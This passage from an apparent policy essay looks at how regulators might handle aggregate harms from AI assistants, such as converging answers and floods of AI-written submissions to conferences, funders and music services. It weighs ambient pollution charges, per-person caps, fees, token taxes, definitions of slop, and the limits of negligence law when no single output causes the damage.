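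Strict standards could also push people toward products the standards don't cover. After Spokane County, Washington, banned phosphates from dishwasher detergent in 2008, some residents drove to Idaho to buy the old kind. If a variety standard made assistants noticeably worse, users could switch to an older open-weight model, just as some people keep old cars when new ones become too expensive.

### Who chooses the target

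Regulators have no obvious target for variety in a model's answers. With lead, EPA could aim for as little as possible because nobody needs it in their blood. Rios-Sialer argues that variety means something only after people decide which differences matter to them. Answers can differ in wording but express the same thought, or express different thoughts that all reflect one culture.

Rios-Sialer illustrates this by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, for love stories about a nurse. By default the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. For the default stories, a repeat rate based on plots might be low, while one based on the characters' sex would be very high. Officials who chose between these measures would be deciding which kind of sameness counts as a problem.

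An independent body could make the choice in public, using evidence from users and from people whom the default answers tend to leave out. It could first require developers to publish several measures of variety, without setting limits. Researchers could then test whether people are worse off when each measure falls, and the regulator could set limits only where they are.

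## Can developers be charged for a total that cannot be divided among them?

Some harms would remain even if every model met its own limit. Four assistants can each offer a varied set of ideas and still all offer the same set, and the extra delay at the planning office has no natural division between the two assistants that lengthen it. For farm pollution that cannot readily be divided among its sources, economists have proposed an ambient charge, under which each suspected source pays according to the total level of pollution rather than its own measured share. Applying this charge to AI developers is an extrapolation, and the AI figures that follow are invented.

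### Why splitting the bill fails

Estimating the damage and dividing the bill equally among developers creates a free-rider problem, in which people do too little because each bears the full burden of their own effort but shares the benefit with everyone else. Holmstrom (1982) analysed this problem for teams of workers in *Moral Hazard in Teams*.

Suppose three partners share a firm's earnings, and nobody can observe how hard each one works. All three work the efficient amount, where a little more effort would earn the firm about as much as that effort is worth to the partner. If one partner slacks off slightly, that partner saves effort worth $30 and the firm loses about $30. Since nobody knows who did it, the only deterrent is to cut everyone's pay by at least $30, or at least $90 in total. But a rule that always pays out exactly what the firm earns can cut total pay by only about $30,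 the amount the firm lost. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, proves that every such rule fails, however complicated.

The problem disappears if the partners sometimes receive less than the firm earns. Suppose efficient effort costs each partner $100 and earns the firm $600. A contract could pay each partner $150 if earnings reach $600 and nothing otherwise. A partner who slacked off would then save at most $100 and lose $150. Someone outside the team has to keep the money the partners forfeit, because they would be tempted to share it. Holmstrom thought this gave firms with outside owners an advantage over partnerships.

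### Segerson's charge

A regulator can act as the outsider, because polluters' payments don't have to equal the damage. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, used this freedom to design a charge for farms that drain into the same stream, and published a version in 1988. Officials measure only the total. Each farm they suspect of contributing then owes

*t*(*x* − *g*) + *k* if *x* is above *g*, and

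*t*(*x* − *g*) if it is not,

where *x* is the measured total, *g* is the target, *t* is the rate per unit and *k* is a fixed penalty for missing the target. When the total is below the target, the payment is negative, so the farm receives a subsidy.

To find the right rate, let *C*(*a*) be the cost to a polluter of cutting its pollution by *a* units, and *D* the damage one unit does. A further unit of cuts costs the polluter *C*′(*a*), the slope of the cost curve. It saves the polluter *t* and also makes the penalty less likely. If it lowers the chance of missing the target by *q*, that is worth *kq*. The polluter therefore keeps cutting until

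*C*′(*a*) = *t* + *kq*.

For society, polluters should ideally stop cutting emissions where a further unit of cuts would cost as much as the damage it prevents, so that *C*′(*a*) = *D*. The regulator can make polluters stop there by choosing *t* and *k* so that *t* + *kq* = *D*. The simplest choice is to have no penalty (*k* = 0) and charge every polluter the full damage from each unit, *t* = *D*.

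Suppose three developers supply all AI assistants, and an index measures how alike published opinion pieces have become. Each point corresponds to $10 million of damage a year. The index is at 60, and each developer can lower it by *a* points at a cost of *a*²/2 million dollars a year. The marginal cost, in millions of dollars per point, is *a*, so a developer that has already cut five points pays about $5 million a year for the next one.

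| Charge per point | Cut by each developer | Index | Damage | Cost of cuts | Damage plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | $600m | $0 | $600m |
| $3.33m each (the bill split three ways) | 3.33 | 50 | $500m | $17m | $517m |
| $10m each (full damage) | 10 | 30 | $300m | $150m | $450m |

If three developers split the charge equally, each saves only a third of the damage it prevents, so each stops after cutting 3.33 points from the index. If each instead pays the full $10 million for every point above the target, each cuts 10 points, which is the efficient amount, and with the target set at 30, nobody owes anything. But if the index ends the year at 33, the excess does $30 million of damage and each developer owes $30 million, so the regulator collects $90 million, three times the damage.

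The charge also works where a total has no natural division among developers. With 98 objections a day, the average delay at the planning office is half a working day. If one developer's assistant removed one objection a day by suggesting that neighbours write joint letters, the delay would fall to a third of a day. Under a charge on delay, that developer would save the charge on the whole difference, and no official would have to work out whose share had fallen. However, each developer's best choice would depend on what the other did, unlike in the index example, where the cuts simply add up.

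### Penalties and subsidies

A fixed penalty can do the same job as the charge, and the regulator never has to pay subsidies. If one more point of cuts lowers the chance of missing the target by five percentage points, a $200 million penalty makes that point worth $10 million to a developer. But an all-or-nothing penalty can have several stable outcomes. Suppose the developers know exactly how their cuts affect the index, and the penalty is $60 million. Each would spend $50 million on cutting ten points to avoid it if it expected the others to do the same. A developer that expected the other two to do nothing would also do nothing, because it couldn't afford to reach the target alone. The developers could also settle on an unfair division, with one cutting 9 points and the others 10.5 each.

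Subsidies have the opposite drawback. Each polluter gets credit for the whole group's reduction, so total payments can far exceed the benefit. Segerson suggests lowering the rate and adding a penalty. In the example, a rate of $3.33 million per point and a penalty of $133 million would leave the incentive unchanged, and the three subsidies for each point would add up to its $10 million benefit.

### Chance, competitors and cost

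According to Segerson, a regulator setting the charge has to know the damage, the polluters' costs and the effect of each polluter's cuts on the total. If every unit does the same damage, the rate equals the damage per unit, but the regulator still has to know the costs to choose the target. In the index example, a regulator who wrongly set the target at 20 would collect $100 million a year from each developer, even though all three were cutting the right amount.

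Firms would also pay for events they didn't control. If one developer released a model that added six points to the index, its two competitors would each owe another $60 million. They would owe the same if a war or an election led columnists to write alike. Segerson would let charges and subsidies build up over time, so that good and bad luck partly cancel. But firms that dislike risk may still not respond as the theory predicts. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work for them.

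Chance matters even more when damage rises faster than the total, because occasional extremes then cause most of the harm. Horan, Claassen and Cooper (2000) point out in *Environmental Risk and Agri-Environmental Policy Design* that a charge aimed at average pollution gives firms too little reason to reduce swings in pollution. Segerson (2022), reviewing almost 40 years of research in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, reports that a rate that rises with the damage can correct this.

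Large bills could also change who stays in the market. For a three-point excess, a start-up with 1% of users would owe $30 million, the same as the largest developer, and might close or never open. The regulator could exempt small firms, but then their cuts would earn them nothing. Segerson's scheme allows a different rate for each polluter, though according to the 1985 paper such differences could be unlawful.

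*Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden* (Karp, 1998) shows that the bills may be smaller than they first appear if the tax rate rises while the total is above target and falls while it is below. Firms then have a second reason to cut, since a lower total now means a lower rate later. That reason is stronger for a firm that pays on everyone's pollution. Suppose the three developers each paid on the whole index, not just the part above the target. If the rate adjusted fast enough, it might settle at $2 million a point, and each would pay $60 million a year. If officials could instead measure and charge for each developer's own ten points, and adjusted the rate at the same speed, it would settle at about $7.3 million a point and each would pay $73 million, so the developers would be better off if their contributions could not be measured separately.

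Subsidies also give firms a reason to collude. Each point below the target would earn the three developers $30 million between them, three times its value to society, so together they would profit from cutting far more than ten points each. With a variety index, they might do this by making their models give deliberately eccentric answers. According to Segerson's 2022 review, regulators can remedy this by setting the target at the efficient total and paying nothing for going below it.

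The charge works only if firms notice their own effect on the total. Karp says it would fail for cars, because each driver reasonably treats the smog as fixed and would see the charge as an unavoidable fee. The regulator would also collect an absurd amount, since a million people each paying for the full damage would pay a million times what the pollution cost.

### What happens in experiments

Economists have tested these charges mostly in experiments where students play polluting firms for money, and the groups usually behave as the theory predicts. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008) found that participants who couldn't talk to one another brought total emissions close to the efficient level under two versions of the charge. Changing the threshold at which the charge began did not affect average emissions, although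 individual decisions became less efficient.

Individuals follow the theory less closely than groups do. Spraggon notes in *Exogenous Targeting Instruments under Differing Information Conditions* that in several experiments the group reached its target while its members made inefficient choices, some cutting too much and others too little. Differences between firms add to the problem, and AI developers differ greatly in size. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* reports six sessions with unequal participants, in which groups could reach the target but with substantial inefficiency and inequality.

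The effect of communication within a group depends on the rule. Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006), in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, found that communication made fixed fines more efficient, probably because people could agree to meet the target together. Under charges combined with subsidies, it led groups to cut too much, as the theory of collusion predicts.

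A split bill may be enough if firms can cooperate. Three developers acting together would count the whole $10 million of damage per point and cut ten points each, while paying a third as much for any excess. Sarr, Bchir and colleagues (2021), in *Is the “average Pigouvian tax” robust to the size of the group*, tested this with 160 students, who could talk before every fourth round. Participants chose the efficient level 78.7% of the time in groups of four, but only 59.9% of the time in groups of eight.

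Sarr and colleagues think the fear of being the only one to cooperate explains much of the difference. A lone cooperator earned 22.5% less than it would have if no one cooperated in the small groups, and 32.2% less in the large ones. When the researchers lowered the damage and the charge so that this loss fell to 10.4%, groups of eight cooperated 84.9% of the time. Group size may therefore matter less than how much a firm stands to lose by cooperating alone.

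Researchers have also run experiments with farmers, coffee mill operators and gold miners, most of which tested group rewards instead of charges. In a 2022 review, Segerson finds the results broadly consistent with those from students, and better where people trusted one another and had strong local leadership. Kotchen and Segerson (2020), in *The Use of Group-Level Approaches to Environmental and Natural Resource Policy*, similarly conclude that a policy requiring coordination works only as well as the group can organise and enforce that coordination.

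### A voluntary target backed by a threat

A regulator may not need to impose the charge. In Segerson and Wu's variant, officials announce a target and let the polluters meet it however they like. The officials study the polluters' costs and impose a permanent charge only if the polluters miss the target. The threat of the charge can therefore avoid the expense of that study.

The charge has to leave firms worse off than if they had met the target, or they will simply wait for it. Suppose it applied only above the target of 30. A developer could do nothing for a year, save $50 million, then cut ten points a year and owe nothing. The regulator can prevent this by starting the charge at a lower level. Segerson and Wu show that the gap between the target and that level must be at least

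*rC*/*t*,

where *C* is now the yearly cost of the developer's share of the cuts and *r* is the interest rate. With *C* at $50 million, *r* at 5% and *t* at $10 million, the gap is a quarter of a point. A developer that waited would owe $2.5 million every year from then on, which at 5% interest is worth $50 million today, exactly what it saved.

With several polluters, the threat of a charge can still fail. If each expects the others to do nothing and can't afford to reach the target alone, nobody acts. Or some may do less than their share while the others still meet the target. Segerson and Wu find that applying the charge retroactively, to the year the group first missed the target, removes both problems.

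In *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006) objected that a retroactive charge would remove much of a voluntary policy's political appeal, and that officials might struggle to collect it from firms that had since closed. They proposed lowering the level at which the charge starts by one unit for each unit by which the group missed the target. They tested this and the original threat on groups of six students, whose payoffs resembled the income of a 200-cow dairy farm. The target was a 40% cut in total emissions, and missing it triggered three rounds of charges.

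Groups that couldn't talk rarely met the target voluntarily. Over 18 rounds, they did so an average of 1.5 times when the charge started just below the target and 5.75 times when it started much lower. Under the new design, which in theory rules out the outcome where nobody acts, they averaged only 3.5. Groups that could talk met the target in 17 rounds on average. The one group that slipped did so because a member typed the wrong number.

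Most people in the silent groups were willing to cooperate, with 58 of 72 cutting at least their share in the first round under the threat. But if each person has a four-in-five chance of cooperating, all six members of a group will cooperate only about a quarter of the time, and one person who does nothing can make the rest fail. Three developers with the same odds would all cooperate about half the time.

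### Florida's Everglades

The closest real policy covers farmland south of Lake Okeechobee in Florida, where phosphorus from fields drains towards the Everglades. Suter and colleagues explain that landowners there, who pay a tax on their land, get a tax break if phosphorus in the water falls by more than 25%, so each landowner's bill depends partly on what the neighbours do. Karp also mentions a Florida policy that taxes dairies around the lake if water quality falls short of targets.

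Since the mid-1990s, phosphorus leaving the farmland has averaged roughly half of what officials would have expected without the programme, so the landowners have cut far more than the law demands. The tax break can't be credited with the whole reduction, because Florida also requires the farms to hold permits, follow approved practices and sample the water they pump off their land. In addition, a few sugar companies farm much of the area, so the largest landowners can see that their own choices affect the total. The Everglades results suggest that group incentives can accompany a large cut in pollution, but they don't show what an ambient charge would achieve without those other rules.

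### Would it work for AI?

The few large AI developers are more like those sugar companies than like motorists, because each knows it can change the total. But where an auditor can test a model directly, as with the voting-age lean, holding each developer responsible for its own model's result is simpler and fairer. An ambient charge is worth considering only for effects that arise from models in combination, such as several assistants offering the same ideas.

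Charging users would fail for the same reason as charging drivers, and people who run open-weight models at home would also be hard to find. Their outputs would still count towards the total. If open-weight models added six points to the index, the three developers would each owe $60 million more without having changed anything. The regulator could raise the target by six points to compensate, but it would first have to estimate the open-weight share, and the charge was supposed to avoid that kind of division.

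Regulators also have no agreed index of convergence on which to base a charge. Lake scientists can measure phosphorus to within a few parts per billion and know roughly what it does to fish. Researchers have several measures of similarity in writing, but these can disagree, and nobody has estimated what a one-point rise in any of them costs society. Kosch and colleagues tracked the share of phrases that conference papers have in common. Under a charge based on that share, developers could have paid for a rise that AI doesn't explain well and then been rewarded when the share fell.

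If researchers did agree on an index, a voluntary target backed by a threat would probably be a better start than an immediate charge. There are few enough developers to negotiate, and talking made the largest difference in Suter and colleagues' experiment. But competition law limits what rivals may agree on, and coordinating their models' answers too closely could make the models more alike. The regulator would probably have to run the talks and restrict them to the target and each firm's share of the work. The threat must also be believable, and the Chesapeake states have seen EPA decline to use its powers for years. In AERE's workshop papers, Braden and Segerson argue for combining imperfect policies that complement one another. A regulator could therefore also keep a variety limit on each model while the group worked towards a shared target.

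Congestion is better suited to an immediate charge, because waiting time is already measured in days and officials can estimate what a day's delay costs. But if a council cut its planning staff, objections would take longer to process and the developers' bills would rise. A council that kept the money would profit from working slowly. The money would therefore have to go to somebody else, and the target would have to assume a fixed number of staff.

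## When the harm is sheer volume, can output be capped or priced?

A council can limit how many objections each resident sends without knowing which AI model wrote them. Conferences, funders and a music service have begun to restrict what people submit or how far it spreads, so there is some early evidence on how well such limits work.

### Cheap writing, costly checking

Suppose a foundation awards 100 grants a year and receives 500 applications. Each application takes a scientist 80 hours to write and reviewers a total of 12 hours to read and discuss. AI then cuts the writing time to 20 hours, and every scientist applies twice as often. Applicants now spend a total of 20,000 hours instead of 40,000, but reviewers spend 12,000 instead of 6,000.

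The foundation can still fund only 100 grants, so an application's chance of success falls from 20% to 10%. A scientist who used to write one application now needs two for about the same chance of a grant. This pushes even reluctant scientists to write more, although every application may be honest and well argued.

### How fast submissions are growing

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. *Explaining the New Policies*, published by STOC, predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list reached 1,665 in early November. If three members of the 99-person committee read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, up from 24. Two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66% in a year. ICLR, a much larger machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 papers for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026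 and 60,000 for 2027.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round in September 2026, with more still to come. Its previous record was 33,640. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most review panels will discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of the usual half. Out of 35,000 applications, roughly 5,000 to 7,000 that would normally be discussed would not be.

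AI is probably not the only cause. AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) shows that NIH made fewer awards and took longer to make them in 2025 and 2026, which gave scientists another reason to apply more often. ICLR also points out that much of the growth in machine-learning research came before AI tools could contribute significantly.

Music services face larger numbers. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the streaming company Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. RightsTech's *Taxing the Slop* gives an earlier count of roughly 75,000 a day, or 44% of uploads. Yet such tracks accounted for only 1–3% of what people played.

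*AI Slop*, by Silbey and Hartzog, describes journals and courts as "drowning" in poor AI-written submissions. Volunteers who maintain free software have to sort through AI-written reports of security flaws, many of them imaginary. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for such reports.

### Fraud, fabrication and honest volume

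Some of these submissions would fail a check on their own, so their harm isn't purely aggregate. A legal brief that cites invented cases is defective even if the court receives no other, and in 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers over one. Fraud also explains much of the AI music. Wendel reports that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-generated tracks on Deezer in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning somebody had manipulated the play counts, typically to collect royalties. Deezer refuses to pay for manipulated plays of any song, whether or not AI made it.

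The STOC conference comes closest to a case where the harm comes from the number of honest submissions. Its committee says that AI now lets people write papers that solve important open problems they don't understand. Such a paper may be correct, so a stricter check for errors would not reduce the number of papers awaiting review.

About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. But it considered many of the group's papers excellent, so a rule excluding all of them would have lost good work.

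### Caps on each person

STOC now limits each author to five papers. ICLR allows 20 per author, but at most one of them can lack a qualified reviewer among its authors. In *Apply Responsibly* (2025), NIH announced that it would limit each lead investigator to six applications a year from September 2025 and would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed. In 2023, Amazon limited self-publishers to three new books a day, which still permits more than a thousand a year.

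A cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it. If 1,000 authors submit one paper each this year and two each next year, submissions double, but a limit of five affects nobody. Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026. ICLR's other limit, on papers without a qualified reviewer, would have affected more people. But such papers were about 20% of all submissions, and only about 40% of them came from authors who had several, so the limit could have removed at most 8% of submissions. ICLR expects that group of authors to be much larger in 2027.

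Submissions kept rising under all three caps. STOC received more than the top of its forecast, ICLR's total tripled, and NIH's reached a record within a year. The caps may still have held the numbers down, since nobody knows how many submissions there would have been without them. STOC's public list, which names authors, could provide a better test. If unusually many people have exactly five papers, the cap probably stopped some of them from submitting more.

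Caps also hurt people who weren't submitting excessively. At STOC, a supervisor who is already an author on five papers can't co-author another with a student. At NIH, revised versions of rejected applications and applications with several lead investigators count towards the annual limit of six, although Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals* notes an exemption for training grants. ICLR concedes that its rules could constrain experienced researchers from other fields and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers. It also warns that qualified reviewers might lend their names to papers they didn't work on to help the authors avoid the one-paper limit.

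Employers could instead cap how much output they reward. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a statement by theory faculty who want hiring departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them. A fourth paper would then not help a job application. This removes a reason to write too much but still lets researchers publish a fourth worthwhile result. However, it works only if most departments adopt it, and assessing each candidate would take longer.

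### Fees and deposits

A fee can take account of how busy an institution is. In the planning-office example, officials can read 100 objections a day. If *m* is the number they can read and *n* the number that arrive, one more objection adds

*m*/(*m* − *n*)²

working days to the total time that objections spend waiting. At 90 objections a day, this comes to one day, and the new objection itself accounts for a tenth of it. At 99 a day, it comes to 100 days, and other people's objections bear 99 of them. The delay that each sender causes for others is therefore 110 times as large in the busier period, and a fee based on it would rise by the same factor.

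Few councils would want to charge residents that much for objecting to a building. Courts have long faced the same difficulty. Filing a civil case in a US federal court costs about $400, but people who can't afford the fee may ask the court to waive it. Waivers protect poor litigants, but someone has to check the requests, and people who qualify have no financial reason to file fewer cases.

Flat fees are easier to justify where people submit things to make money. Suppose Deezer charged $1 per track. A band that released 12 songs a year would pay $12, while someone who uploaded 1,000 tracks a day would pay $365,000 a year. The fee would hurt prolific amateurs whose songs earn almost nothing. One company would also find it hard to introduce the fee alone, because uploaders could move to services that don't charge.

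A deposit costs careful people less. If ICLR took $200 per paper and kept it only when it rejected the paper without a full review, authors in the group that lost a quarter of its papers this way would pay $50 per paper on average, and authors whose papers always reached review would pay nothing. But a deposit does little to reduce the number of sincere submissions. If all 99 planning objections are sincere and relevant, every resident gets the money back and the queue is as long as before.

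### Proof that the author understands

STOC requires a video for every submission. Its *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the problem, the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC treats a paper without one as withdrawn, so the number under review may be lower than 1,665. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk.

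The video works like a submission fee, except that it takes authors' time instead of money. If recording one takes four hours, an author with five papers spends 20 hours recording, however quickly AI wrote the proofs. Watching every video once at 25 minutes each would take the committee nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours per member. Reviewers don't have to watch, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

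The video requirement could hurt people who speak English with difficulty or present badly, even if they fully understand their work. STOC allows authors to request exceptions. It has also ended anonymous submission, partly because a video would reveal the author anyway, so reviewers may favour famous names. Authors will learn the decisions in February 2027, and until then there will be little evidence on whether the requirement improves the programme.

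Another approach is to examine how people wrote their papers. NeurIPS (2026), another large machine-learning conference, used detection software on 969 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The software flagged 273 (28.2%) as significantly AI-written. The conference now requires authors whose papers show heavy AI involvement to supply an audit trail showing they followed its policy. Authors who kept no drafts could struggle to provide one, and innocent authors flagged by mistake would have to provide one too. The organisers must also read the trails, which adds to the checking they were trying to reduce.

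### Closing the channel or automating the reader

The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* took the most drastic step in February 2023, when it temporarily stopped accepting submissions. *What's AI Slop?* (Solove, 2026) quotes an account by the journalist Max Read, in which the magazine was on course to receive as many AI-generated stories as legitimate ones. The editor, Neil Clarke, could recognise the AI stories easily, but only by opening thousands of submissions. Closing submissions stops the excess volume, but it also shuts out honest writers. New writers lose the most because established ones can often reach an editor some other way.

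Institutions can use AI to read submissions instead of limiting them. STOC lets reviewers use language models to check proofs and earlier work, as long as people make the judgements, whereas NIH prohibits its reviewers from using AI for their critiques. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that, in a competition funded by UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, AI rejected half the applications from cybersecurity researchers before any person had read them.

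Halving the pile in this way saves a great deal of time, but only if nobody checks the rejections. Unusual proposals could suffer most, since the automatic evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested tended to prefer common arguments to rare ones. Human reviewers under pressure may have a similar bias. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare two proposals, one to study news systems in a language with few speakers and the other to study an English-language system. The English project has data and early results, so a panel could reasonably call it more feasible. If panels keep choosing on that basis, the smaller language will stay poorly studied for lack of earlier research.

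A funder could test for these losses by having people read a random sample of the applications the software rejected. If they would have funded 4 out of 200, the same rate across 10,000 rejections would mean about 200 lost projects.

### Labels without recommendations

Deezer accepts AI-generated music but labels it and keeps it out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Between January 2025 and August 2026 it removed more than 42 million tracks from recommendations. It also plans to let listeners exclude AI music from search results by the end of 2026.

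This protects listeners' attention without silencing anybody, and listeners could hardly protect it themselves. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't distinguish two AI songs from a human one. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) also reports that 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one such track in their playlists.

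The effect on royalties could also be large. If a service divides its revenue by share of plays, AI tracks with 1–3% of plays take 1–3% of the money from everyone else. If 85% of those plays are fraudulent and earn nothing, the remaining plays are only about 0.15–0.45% of the total. Deezer says that excluding AI tracks from recommendations limits this loss further, but it has published no comparison with what people would play if it recommended them normally. It also sells its detection software, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the approach as a success.

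Uploads have continued to rise, so Deezer still has to store and scan the tracks. One company's policy probably has little influence on supply when uploaders can earn money elsewhere. Deezer's policy hurts musicians who make songs with AI in good faith and anyone whose work its software misidentifies. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of 90,000 human-made tracks a day, 90 would disappear from recommendations. A quick appeal would matter most to unknown musicians, because few fans would search for them by name.

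### Taxing output

A tax would apply earlier, when a model generates text or music, so it could cover output sent to many institutions. RightsTech describes a proposal by the technologist Mike Pepi for "a minuscule tax" on the largest AI companies to fund cultural institutions, artists and researchers. Critics object that nobody can agree which content is bad enough to tax. RightsTech suggests avoiding this problem by taxing the quantity of output, so that producing 75,000 low-value songs would cost a little more. It does not settle how much a company such as OpenAI should pay when other companies' products use its models to generate output.

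A quantity tax depends on each firm's own output, which its servers can count, whereas an ambient charge depends on the total level. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey by Juliette Faivre and Sarah Cen, includes computing power and tokens (the word fragments that models process) among the possible things to tax. A tax on a poor proxy for the harm it is meant to reduce will discourage useful activity too much and harmful activity too little.

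Token use is a poor measure of how much someone adds to congestion. Suppose a planning objection is 1,000 tokens long, and an official who earns $50 an hour takes five minutes to read it, which costs about $4. A token tax would have to be $4,000 per million tokens to cover that cost. At that rate, a programmer who used five million tokens in a day to repair a hospital's software would owe $20,000 without adding to anyone's queue. At $1 per million tokens, the programmer would owe only $5, but the person who sent the objection would owe a tenth of a cent. No flat rate can deter the objection and spare the programmer, because the programmer uses 5,000 times as many tokens.

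Taxing each finished item would remove the effect of length, but a song generated for a child's birthday would still be taxed as much as one uploaded to Deezer. Electricity is easier to measure, and Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' use of it. But electricity use is an even worse guide to congestion than tokens, because it also covers training and the many computing tasks unrelated to AI.

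A high tax would also be easy to avoid. Companies could move their computing to another country, and nobody would count the tokens of people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Companies that did pay would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Faivre and Cen point out that this can be useful, because higher prices are how such a tax reduces the harmful activity. But a flat token tax would also raise the price for the hospital's programmer.

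A low tax makes more sense as a way to raise money, another purpose the survey discusses. At $1 per million tokens, 100 trillion taxable tokens would bring in $100 million, some of which could pay for more officials. If the planning office that receives 99 objections a day could read 110 instead of 100, the average delay would fall from one working day to about a tenth of a working day. The legislature would have to reserve the money for this purpose, or the government could spend it on something else.

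### Could a rule single out slop?

A tax could spare useful output if lawmakers could define what to tax. Silbey and Hartzog propose a definition of AI slop, a popular term for mass-produced AI content. A generative system produces it "with little exertion" by the person responsible, it places an unequal burden on whoever receives it, and it tends to degrade a cultural domain such as research, creative work or the workplace. In a passage that Solove quotes, they say slop can do this by flooding a field, devaluing human effort and introducing errors. They treat all three elements of the definition as matters of degree.

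The definition describes the planning office's problem well but would be hard to apply to a single objection. One resident might visit the site, spend an hour checking the plans and then have an assistant write up the findings. Another might type one sentence and get a nearly identical text. Only the second resident made little effort, but the official couldn't tell which was which. An audit trail might help, but it would give officials more to read. Saving effort can also be the assistant's main benefit, for example to someone whose disability makes writing painful.

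An objection takes about five minutes of the official's time however many others arrive, but its effect on the planning system depends on that number. When the office receives 50 a day, one more makes almost no difference, while at 99 it delays many others. The same text, written with the same effort, could therefore count as slop in one week and not in another, and the sender couldn't know in advance.

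There is also little agreement on what slop is. Weedon, François and Ponak (2026), in *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, found no consensus definition among the researchers, journalists and industry staff they brought together. They cite a study in which professional editors' judgements of slop were subjective and existing software could not reliably reproduce them. They also warn that the term could become a partisan weapon, as "fake news" did after starting as a description. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, defend slop as culture that meets a real demand.

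A magazine can use the definition in its guidelines, because it may reject stories for any reason and writers can go elsewhere. A law that imposed a tax or a penalty would need a clearer test. The most promising part of the definition is the burden on recipients, as long as officials measure it for a whole channel. The law could let a council cap objections per person when the average delay passed half a working day, and require it to lift the cap once the delay fell. The cap would also apply to people who wrote their own objections, so officials would not have to decide which objections were slop.

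## Who is liable when no single output caused the damage?

A limit on objections can shorten future queues, but it doesn't compensate a builder who has already lost money waiting in one. The builder could sue the developers whose assistants helped people write the objections. In an ordinary negligence case, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the plaintiff was injured, and that the injury would not have happened without the breach.

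### Injury, breach and cause

The builder can show an injury. Suppose idle machinery costs $2,000 a day, and AI assistance raises the number of objections from 90 a day to 99. If the extra objections add 0.9 days of delay, the builder loses $1,800.

Breach is harder to show, because helping residents write sincere, relevant objections isn't obviously careless. It is also hard to show in the voting-age case, since no law requires an assistant to favour each side equally often.

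The but-for test can identify too many causes or too few. In the queue, removing any one of the 99 objections would cut the average delay to half a day. Under the test, every sender, including those who wrote without AI, therefore caused half the delay. In the referendum, even all of a model's outputs taken together may fail the test. Suppose the noes would have won by 30,000 votes, but two assistants each switch 20,000 votes to yes. Either assistant alone would have changed the result, so neither was necessary.

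Courts make an exception when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, and they hold both fire-setters liable. That exception would cover the two assistants. Ten assistants that each switched 2,000 votes would also change the result, but the exception in its simplest form would not cover them because no single assistant would be necessary or sufficient.

US federal courts also require standing, meaning a personal stake in the case. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required an injury that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. In *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), it held that Wisconsin voters could not sue over the effect of electoral maps on the state legislature as a whole, and had to show harm in their own districts. A voter who complained that an AI assistant had tilted public debate would probably fail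 for a similar reason.

Congress can't simply waive this requirement. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for the false flags only to the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses. A federal law that awarded $100 to every user of a slanted assistant could fail for the same reason. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are looser.

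### Parfit's harmless torturers

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the moral puzzle underlying this legal difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a thousand torturers each have one victim, attached to a machine, and each turns the machine's switch a thousand times. Victims don't notice any single turn, but a thousand turns cause agony, so each torturer plainly does wrong. Now suppose each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

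Parfit thought the torturers still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together cause harm. Critics ask why any one torturer should stop if stopping would relieve nobody.

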